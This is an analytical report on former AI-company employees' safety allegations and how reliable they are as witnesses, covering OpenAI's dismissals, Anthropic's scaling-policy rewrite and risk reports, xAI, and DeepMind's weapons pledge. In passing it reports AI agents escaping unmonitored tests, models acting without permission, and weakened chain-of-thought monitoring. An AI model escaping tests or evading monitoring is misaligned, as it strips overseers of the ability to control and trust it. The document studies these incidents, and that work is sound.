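The dismissals could have frightened the remaining staff even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees who don't know those reasons may avoid useful conversations with evaluators to be on the safe side. The three dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They heard from people inside OpenAI, but they had just lost their jobs and may have heard mostly from sympathisers. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence.

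### Developments since the dismissals

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply.

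The lawmakers called Korbak, Balesni and Wang "apparent whistleblowers", but the three researchers deny revealing anything confidential and say they were doing work that OpenAI had assigned or allowed. If they are right, a promise to protect whistleblowers, who reveal what an employer wants to keep hidden, would not have helped them. They would have needed clear rules about their ordinary work and a fair hearing before OpenAI dismissed them.

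Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote in Casar's letter that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

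Constantin's account does not suggest that OpenAI punished the two employees, so in that narrow sense they were free to speak. But the company went ahead without fixing the problem, and its models later got out during a test that it was not monitoring. If the Times account is accurate, the warning reached people with the power to act on it, and they put commercial deadlines first. A policy against retaliation does not prevent that, and OpenAI's statement that it encourages staff to raise concerns could be true even if those concerns make little difference.

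The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. So far, this fear has not come true. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and in November OpenAI included METR in its first embedded assessments. This counts in the company's favour, but the assessments will be less useful if staff do not feel free to talk to the assessors.

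### Why the exit agreements were easier to settle

Within a day of Vox's first report, OpenAI admitted that its exit papers threatened former employees' equity, and within a week it began releasing people from the terms. It had little choice, because it had given similar papers to many people, any of whom could have shown a copy to a journalist. Readers could see what the papers required without having to trust Piper, Kokotajlo or Altman. The papers were less useful for establishing what Altman had known, because a signature on them did not show what the signer knew about the terms.

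OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, and the facts differ in each case. Korbak says that OpenAI explained its decision to him only orally, and some of the messages that might have mattered no longer exist. Most of the remaining records belong to the company. Outsiders therefore have to compare the researchers' three detailed accounts with OpenAI's vague one, and both sides have an obvious interest in defending their own conduct. The researchers' accounts deserve somewhat more weight because they contain details that OpenAI could disprove but has not publicly tried to. But an employer may stay quiet about a personnel matter even when it has nothing to hide, so the reason for the dismissals remains disputed.

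## What have former staff of other AI companies alleged?

Former employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have also criticised how their companies handle AI risks. Much of this criticism is about the companies taking too many risks, rather than misleading the public. The best-known critic is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026.

### Coxon's resignation posts

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with 6 million for Leike's thread in 2024.

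Most of the posts were about motives and beliefs. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were locked in a race, because they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. This accuses them of recklessness, but hardly of concealment. As paddo points out, Anthropic was founded on the same argument for getting there first.

One post did compare public statements with private ones. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He named no executives or interviews, so nobody can check whether a particular person said one thing to a reporter and another to him.

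The fear was public. In 2024, Toner cited Amodei's public estimate of the risk, among other statements, to the Senate. If Coxon is right, the gap is mostly in tone, and executives sound calmer in interviews than in the office. That could still mislead people who only see the interviews.

Three colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". paddo argues that such replies turned one man's claim into "a disclosure". The replies corroborate what Coxon wrote about beliefs inside the company, but none of the three, as quoted, said that an executive had played down the danger to the press.

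Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This statement is more useful to outsiders than his percentage because they can compare it with anything Anthropic says about being ready to build superintelligence.

### Coxon's interviews and testimony

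Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in an interview the day after he resigned, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about what would happen next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The Next Web likewise noted that he had not called the safety work at either company fake, but thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under.

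Anthropic had recently announced steps to "prioritize safety over speed" where the two conflicted, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anyone who read only Coxon's posts would probably conclude that he thought this was false, but when a reporter asked, he had no example of Anthropic choosing speed. That helps Anthropic, though he may not have been in a position to see one. He told Axios that he had been at the company for four months, and he worked on pretraining, although ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a safety researcher.

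On 5 October he testified voluntarily to the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. He said the companies had a "startup mindset" of moving fast and fixing things later, which "works for a photo sharing app" but not for AI (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). He also said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer checked it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

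Coxon's remark about code is the easiest of his claims to check, and Anthropic has since confirmed part of it. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in a securities filing later that month that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It said its engineers were increasingly directing and reviewing the work. Coxon's complaint that the reviews had become careless remains untested. Software companies usually keep records of who approved each change, so Anthropic could show how long its engineers spent on reviews and how often they rejected Claude's code. It would help if Coxon said whether he had seen careless reviews at Anthropic, OpenAI or both.

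Responding to the warning, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". He had just published an essay in which he called for the industry to slow down, which Coxon described to ABC News as "a substantial step" towards what he wanted. But they disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

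According to paddo, Anthropic also told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Coxon could accept that statement and still think the whole industry's safeguards were too weak.

### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 in a letter posted on X. He wrote that the "world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other crises.

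He came closest to an accusation when he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He said the same of himself and of society in general. He named no decision that went wrong and no public statement that was untrue, so there is very little for an outsider to check. The letter is not evidence that Anthropic misled anyone.

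About two weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise. Sharma did not mention the policy in his letter, though he may have known the change was coming, since rewriting a company's main safety policy takes time.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards the company had to have in place before its models became more dangerous. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment.

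The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 begins with recommendations for the whole industry. It then sets out a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for the company's own work and requires the company to publish risk reports, some of which outsiders review. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

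The old promise therefore depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough. The new one allows the company to continue even if it finds that they are not, because a competitor is level with it.

Anthropic was open about this. An executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In its post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework".

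Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its word. On a strict reading it did not, because rewriting a policy does not breach it. The same is true of OpenAI's rewriting of its Preparedness Framework. To show a breach, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic trained or released a model before 24 February 2026 without the safeguards that the policy then required. Neither Coxon nor Sharma alleged this.

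The strict reading is rather generous, though. A promise to pause only matters when a company has something to lose by pausing, and anyone could have predicted in 2023 that pausing would mean falling behind competitors. People who trusted Anthropic more because of the promise got less than they had reason to expect. Anthropic admits the change, and the remaining argument is about how binding the promise ever was.

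Anthropic had amended the policy four more times by July. At least one amendment strengthened outside checks. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and the trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

### What METR found in the risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports contain more specific evidence about its safety work than either resignation does. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

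Anthropic also admitted to problems more concrete than anything Coxon and Sharma mentioned. The incidents Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report* include a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also admitted that it had let its grading of models put pressure on their chain of thought. If a model's written reasoning affects its score, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and people who monitor it will then learn less about what it is doing.

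METR had already worked on Anthropic's previous risk report. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI that automates research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. Its second review, in October, covered misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

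Critics and defenders of Anthropic can each quote half of this to support their view. Both halves can be true, because a conclusion can be correct even if the argument for it is weak. But METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will not last. If the risk was low because the models were limited, a July estimate is weak evidence about the models Anthropic trains next.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the closest the record comes to documenting a gap between what Anthropic told the public and its internal practice, and it came from a third-party evaluator, not a former employee. It does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Details of how monitoring fails could help an attacker or a model evade it, and a company that wanted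 to hide the examples could have kept them from METR too. Still, people who read only the public version got too favourable a picture of the monitoring, and they have to rely on METR's account of how much weaker it was.

### Anthropic's exit agreements

In the summer of 2024, soon after OpenAI's exit papers became public, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that Anthropic had also asked at least one departing employee to sign a secret non-disparagement agreement. He said he had private information that he couldn't share.

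Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum within days. He confirmed that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the terms. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. He denied that the company had ever tied the terms to vested equity.

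Anthropic has admitted to the agreements, but the denial about equity is the company's own claim. If the denial is true, Anthropic's terms were very different from OpenAI's, because an employee who refuses severance pay gives up only an extra payment, not equity. Still, silence from people who left Anthropic before mid-2024 is as hard to interpret as silence from OpenAI's former staff. Anthropic's correction also depended on someone outside the company raising the matter.

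### The Center for AI Safety's statement and the training delay

Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that by late November 2026 Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion and was losing some of the allies who had helped build it. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, The Next Web reported. Some signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

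The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Anthropic does both in public, so the accusation resembles a gap claim only in contrasting the company's words with its actions. Anthropic has said for years that AI could be catastrophic and that it intends to be among the companies building it. The organisers also cited the withdrawn promise to pause, which was public too. A thousand signatures show that many people find Anthropic's position indefensible, but they add no inside knowledge. Accelerationists and safety researchers probably signed for different reasons.

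Twelve days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

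A delay like this costs money, and Anthropic's current policy does not appear to have required it, so it is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic will always choose speed. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

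### xAI

In February 2026, two former employees of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, anonymously told The Verge that xAI disregarded safety. One called safety "a dead org" at the company, and the other said that Musk wanted its chatbot, Grok, to be more "unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at xAI and that he did not want a powerless department meant to reassure outsiders.

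In this reply, Musk more or less conceded that xAI lacked a conventional safety team but disputed that it needed one. An organisation chart would show who was assigned to safety, but not whether engineers in other teams did safety work, as Musk implied. Records of the tests xAI ran before each release of Grok would be better evidence.

A former engineer sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had fired him over his safety warnings. The claim is untested, and a complaint gives only one side's account, but the case could force xAI to produce the warnings and its reasons for dismissing him.

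xAI missed a deadline for its risk policy, a small failure that can be confirmed without an insider's account. In February 2025 the company published a draft of the policy and said it would release a revised version within three months. It released one in August, about three months late.

xAI has also avoided some of the scrutiny that its competitors accepted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent staff to the New York City Council's hearing. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit after it did not respond to requests to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The company replied to the subpoena, Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reported, but it sent no one. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, plans to go to court over this, according to Stan.

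### Google DeepMind and the weapons pledge

Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026, has made the most specific claim that a company other than OpenAI did not match its public safety statements in practice. His claim concerns what customers may do with the company's models, not how it tests or secures them. He made the claim in his essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, and the council later subpoenaed him to testify.

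He cited several public commitments. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had said that the terms of the company's 2014 sale to Google barred military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind pledged that it would "neither participate in nor support" designing, making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons. Google's AI principles of the same year ruled out AI for weapons designed to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms.

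On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without those bans. In a later interview, he said "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner wrote that the two statements could not both be true, and he pointed this out to colleagues at the time.

Turner is right that the text of the principles changed a great deal, as anyone can check by reading the old and new versions. Hassabis may have meant that the values behind the text were the same, for example that benefits should outweigh harms. But most people who heard his statement would have assumed the ban on weapons was still there.

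In 2026 Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, which had been pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner had tried to prevent this. He sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures, and Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff. Turner says they never replied and that he learned of the deal from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m. He also organised a petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, which more than 250 DeepMind employees signed, according to Turner's Substack, turntrout.

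The deal did not break Google's AI principles, because the company had removed the relevant bans a year earlier. The 2018 pledge is a better basis for the claim, since it was a separate document that Google could not cancel by revising its principles. Turner wrote that the contract and the new principles "appear to violate" it. He was right to hedge, because he knew his own campaign first-hand but described the contract's terms from press reports, and the deal is classified. Google could also argue that selling a general-purpose model to an army is not supporting autonomous weapons, even if the contract doesn't forbid that use. Critics would answer that "support" is a broad word and that the Pentagon had asked for the freedom to use the model that way.

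The removal of the bans has been admitted, but the alleged breach of the pledge has not been tested. The contract would do much to settle whether the pledge was breached, as would an explanation from Hassabis or Dean, who both signed it, of how they reconcile it with the deal. A Google spokesperson declined to comment to The Straits Times before the council hearing.

Three current DeepMind employees and one former employee described tensions to Fortune (2026) over delayed models, departures and the defence contracts. Their complaints were partly about whether Google was losing the AI race, which is close to the opposite of Coxon's concern. Mitchell's 2024 Senate testimony about Google dealt mostly with how the company rewarded staff.

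### Why is so much of the record about OpenAI?

OpenAI may have behaved worse than Anthropic. The best evidence is its threat to cancel vested equity, because OpenAI admitted the threat and Anthropic denies having done the same. Some of the other evidence applies to both companies. Anthropic's agents also got out of their tests in 2026, and both companies weakened published safety commitments.

Who leaves a company does more to explain allegations by its former staff than how many leave. When several well-known researchers changed jobs in June 2026, Google was hit hardest, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, for Anthropic. People who move to a competitor may have no complaint about safety, or may not want to start a new job by making one. OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024,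 who were the people most likely to know what it had promised and to mind if it fell short.

Litigation has made a bigger difference. Without Musk v. Altman, the public would probably never have heard Murati's account of the safety board, let alone under oath. Musk had the money and motive to sue a competitor. No similar trial seems to have examined how Anthropic or Google DeepMind reviews its models, so their former executives have not had to answer the same questions.

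Press attention is harder to assess. Fortune (2026) wrote that more senior people had given Coxon's warning at least four times since 2023, and that only its reach and the political moment were new. But the attention produced few facts that anyone could check. Kokotajlo's story about GPT-4 in India reached far fewer people, yet it led to a denial from Microsoft and eventually an admission.

OpenAI has also made more promises that critics can check. It promised a fifth of its computing power to one field of research, and a company that never made such a promise could devote far less without contradicting itself. Companies that promise little will therefore tend to look better in a search for broken promises. Campbell, who testified against OpenAI, still thought its approach to safety was better than xAI's.

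A fair comparison would require examining several companies in the same way over the same period. METR began to do this in early 2026 with a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, but not xAI.

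## How reliable are former employees as witnesses?

Most of the allegations against OpenAI and its competitors come from former employees. They saw things that outsiders did not, but many left unhappy, and some now run competing companies or campaign for stricter rules. Their reliability is easier to judge case by case than as a group. The relevant questions are what the witness could have known about the event and what they stood to gain or lose by describing it.

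### What they knew and what they risked

The best reason to believe former employees is that they were there. Leike knew whether his team got the computing power it asked for, and Murati took part in the conversations she described. An outsider would need the company's records to learn the same things.

Some also gave up or risked money to speak freely, as Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner did when they refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was responding to a common suspicion that frightening talk about AI is meant to advertise how powerful a company's models are. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so a warning that hurt only Anthropic might have benefited him, but he criticised both companies. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was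 sincere, but he could still be wrong.

People who left at different times have made similar complaints. Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and Robinson in October 2026, and both blamed the company's preference for speed. Robinson had seen more than two years of launches that Saunders had not. But he could have read Saunders's testimony, and people can agree more easily about something as broad as speed than about a single event.

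Murati, Campbell, McCauley and Toner testified under oath in Musk v. Altman. Perjury means knowingly lying, so the threat of prosecution mainly discourages a witness from inventing a conversation or a date. It does little to prevent honest mistakes, and it hardly affects opinions, such as Campbell's view that OpenAI's new directors lacked safety experience. Altman also testified under oath, so when his account conflicts with Murati's, the oath gives little reason to believe one over the other.

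### Grievances, new jobs and hindsight

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, so all four have an obvious reason to resent it, but resentment is poor evidence of who was right. Aschenbrenner would probably be angry whether OpenAI had punished him for his security memo or dismissed him for a leak he considered harmless. It matters more that, by his account, he wrote the memo before he had any quarrel with the company.

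Some former employees now have interests that could affect their testimony. Murati runs an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Sutskever founded another, Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo's forecasting group may get more attention when people distrust AI companies. However, people often choose such work because of what they already believe. For example, in *OpenAI #8*, thezvi quotes a New York Times report that Kokotajlo urged Altman to "pivot to safety" in 2023, while Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI.

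*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how sceptics quickly questioned Coxon's motives. The researcher Parker Thayer found that people who fear extinction from AI had amplified Coxon's posts within minutes. He argued that they belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies, since two donors behind those networks had also invested in Anthropic. Musk, who owns a competitor, called the affair a "psy op". The rapid amplification shows that Coxon had organised sympathisers, but not that anyone paid or directed him. It also has no bearing on whether he described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, and three of them confirmed under their own names that he had.

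A more serious problem is that few people see the whole of a large company. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on its board, yet he testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. A junior engineer could just as easily not know. A former employee who says "I saw this happen" is therefore more reliable than one who says "this never happened", because the second would have to know what everyone else was doing.

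Hindsight can also distort a witness's judgement. Robinson resigned after the break-ins of summer 2026, when working habits that had once seemed normal looked reckless. He may be right about them, but a warning written before the break-ins would be stronger evidence, because hindsight could not have shaped it. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly complained about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face incident would be better witnesses on this point, if their messages survive.

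### Witnesses in a competitor's lawsuit

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year. Khaleej Times pointed out that he stood to benefit if the suit hindered a competitor. Time (2026) reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor". OpenAI also tried to introduce Musk's messages as evidence of his "motive and bias". According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the judge refused because OpenAI's lawyers should have offered them while Musk was testifying.

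Musk's interest affected which witnesses his lawyers called and what they asked them. His lawyers had no reason to ask about safety reviews that went well, so the trial produced more evidence of failures than of successes. OpenAI's lawyers could bring out favorable evidence in cross-examination, as they did when Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

Musk's interest did not give Murati a reason to lie. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI itself used her deposition and McCauley's to show that the company's leaders believed advanced AI required enormous outside investment. That would make it awkward for OpenAI to dismiss the two women as Musk's witnesses on everything else.

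OpenAI's lawyers also raised Toner's connections to Anthropic. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, shows Sarah Eddy asking about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to the husband of Anthropic's president. Sutskever recalled that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic just after removing Altman, and that Toner was the most supportive director. If he remembered correctly, it is reasonable to wonder whether she preferred Anthropic, but that has little bearing on whether Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval. Toner also passed up a chance to damage OpenAI when Hawley invited her to call Altman's Senate testimony false.

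Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026). The verdict does not show whom the jurors believed, because they found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026).

### When two witnesses count as one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a witness would allege a skipped safety review 80% of the time if the company had skipped it, and 20% of the time if it had not. The allegation is four times as likely if it is true, so it multiplies the odds that the company skipped the review by four. A reader who started with even odds should now put them at 4 to 1. A second witness strengthens the evidence only if the two learned about the event separately.

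If one former employee's account raises the odds that a claim is true from even to 4 to 1, a second witness who found out independently multiplies them by four again, to 16 to 1. If the second is only repeating what the first said, the odds stay near 4 to 1, though they may rise slightly because the second witness presumably found the first believable.

Readers often don't know which situation they are in. If they think the two are equally likely, the chance of hearing both allegations is 72% if the claim is true (halfway between 80% and 64%) and 12% if it is false (halfway between 20% and 4%). The odds are then 6 to 1.

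| How the second witness knew | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Found out independently | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Equally likely to have found out or repeated it | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Repeated the first witness | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Murati and Sutskever both accused Altman of lying about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever's memo to three of OpenAI's directors had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon and the Deployment Safety Board. In his deposition, Sutskever said that every screenshot in that section came from Murati, that he had believed the information she gave him, and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

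The two therefore count as little more than one witness on this point. McCauley adds little independent evidence because she was one of the directors who received the memo.

The memo also helps Murati because it shows that she was telling this story in 2023, before Musk sued and while she still worked at OpenAI. She therefore did not invent it for the trial. Eddy's questions identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, so Molo's claim that Altman released it without a review conflicts with Murati's sworn account.

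Murati and Sutskever are more independent of each other on the broader claim that Altman told different people different things. Murati said he did this to her and other executives. Sutskever testified from first-hand knowledge that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But he and Murati had discussed Altman, and may have come to see ordinary confusion as dishonesty. Toner's view was not wholly independent either, since she testified that Sutskever's concerns were a starting point for the decision to remove Altman, according to Fortune. The broader claim also concerns how Altman managed people, and would not show that any public statement about safety was false.

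### Staff who stayed

Employees who are satisfied with their company's safety work rarely announce it, and reporters have less reason to call them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, is an exception. He told the jury in May 2026 that the company was deeply committed to safety, and he praised Altman and Brockman's leadership. Under cross-examination, he said his OpenAI equity was worth more than $10 million (Local News Matters, 2026). Readers who discount Aschenbrenner's evidence because OpenAI dismissed him should also discount Achiam's because of his equity. But three months before he testified, OpenAI had disbanded the team he led, so he defended the company despite having a possible grievance.

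Achiam had made a more detailed defence in June 2024, in reply to the Right to Warn letter. In posts that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that staff who worried about AGI had always been free to say so publicly, with the support of the companies' leaders, as long as they did not share confidential information. He feared that the letter's proposals would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they saw fit, and that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

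Some evidence supports his first point, since hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a petition in 2026 to slow down the industry's most advanced work. But a company can tolerate general fears about AI more easily than a complaint about one of its own tests, and an employee usually can't make such a complaint without confidential information.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with Achiam about the meetings. She wrote that colleagues had invited her to launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, even though she might delay the product. She also praised Anthropic's anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Her account is first-hand, but a company may listen to one respected colleague and ignore others.

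Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, signed the letter but wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. The number of signatures therefore overstates how many people were accusing their own company.

### Why honest claims can be vague

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who now works at METR, signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when she left. But in a comment quoted by thezvi, she listed confidentiality agreements first among the things that discourage people from criticising AI companies, because they cover anything an employee saw at the company. She also mentioned informal pressure, such as a company becoming less keen to collaborate on research.

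A former employee who keeps a confidentiality promise can say that they lost faith in the company, but not which test or meeting caused it. OpenAI released Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there in 2017, from his non-disparagement agreement, but he thought he was still forbidden to acknowledge that it had existed, so he asked permission before mentioning it.

A witness with detailed evidence and one with only a bad impression may make similarly vague public statements. Suppose 80% of witnesses with detailed evidence and 90% of the others would be vague. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a witness had detailed evidence should lower that only to about 47% after hearing a vague statement.

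Vagueness is a stronger reason to doubt a former employee when confidentiality does not explain it. Adler could quote exact promises about testing because he was working from public documents. Someone who criticised a published policy but could not say which part was wrong would deserve less benefit of the doubt, as would a vague witness in a deposition, where witnesses generally have to answer specific questions.

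Kokotajlo's account of a GPT-4 test in India shows the risk of dismissing a thinly supported claim too soon. Madhyamam reported that Microsoft confirmed the test only after the New Yorker investigated. It also quoted Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, as saying the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

### What research on corporate fraud found

Economists have studied whistleblowers in more detail in cases of financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 lawsuits by US investors from 1996 to 2004. They excluded smaller companies and cases that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds. Employees brought 17% of these to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The economists attribute this to employees coming across evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for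 it.

Money made employees more likely to report fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of what it recovers, and such cases are especially common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that these rewards had not increased frivolous suits. This suggests that a witness who stands to gain money is not necessarily unreliable.

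Of the cases with a named employee, 82% included an allegation that the person was fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed for speaking up.

*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,133 cases that US authorities brought between 1978 and 2012, 145 of which involved whistleblowers. After allowing for the severity of the offence and other differences, it found that companies paid about $77 million more on average when a whistleblower was involved, and that employees' prison sentences were almost 22 months longer. Whistleblowers probably gave the authorities useful evidence, but their cases may also have been worse in ways the researchers could not measure.

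These studies do not show how often whistleblowers are right. Call and colleagues included only cases in which the authorities took action, and Dyck and colleagues left out lawsuits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. An employee whose accusation turned out to be unfounded would probably not appear in either study.

The finding about access should apply to AI companies, since an engineer can notice a missing safety test much as an accountant can notice a false invoice. The finding about rewards is less relevant, because someone who reports a broken voluntary promise usually has no claim to a share of a fine. Dyck and colleagues removed 14 cases in which the company could not have known that its optimistic statements would prove wrong. When a former employee criticises a safety test that looked adequate until something went wrong, readers can likewise ask whether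 the company could have known that the test was inadequate.

The biggest difference from fraud cases is that many safety commitments are voluntary rather than required by law, and the company can rewrite them. A former employee may therefore describe an event accurately but be wrong to call it a broken promise.

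## When is a misleading safety claim unlawful, and who can check it?

Former employees have accused AI companies of breaking promises, rushing tests and neglecting security, but none of this is automatically illegal. In the United States, a misleading safety statement usually becomes unlawful if a company makes it to customers or investors, or if a statute covers that kind of statement.

### Deceiving customers

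The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, the agency has to show that a company said something, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

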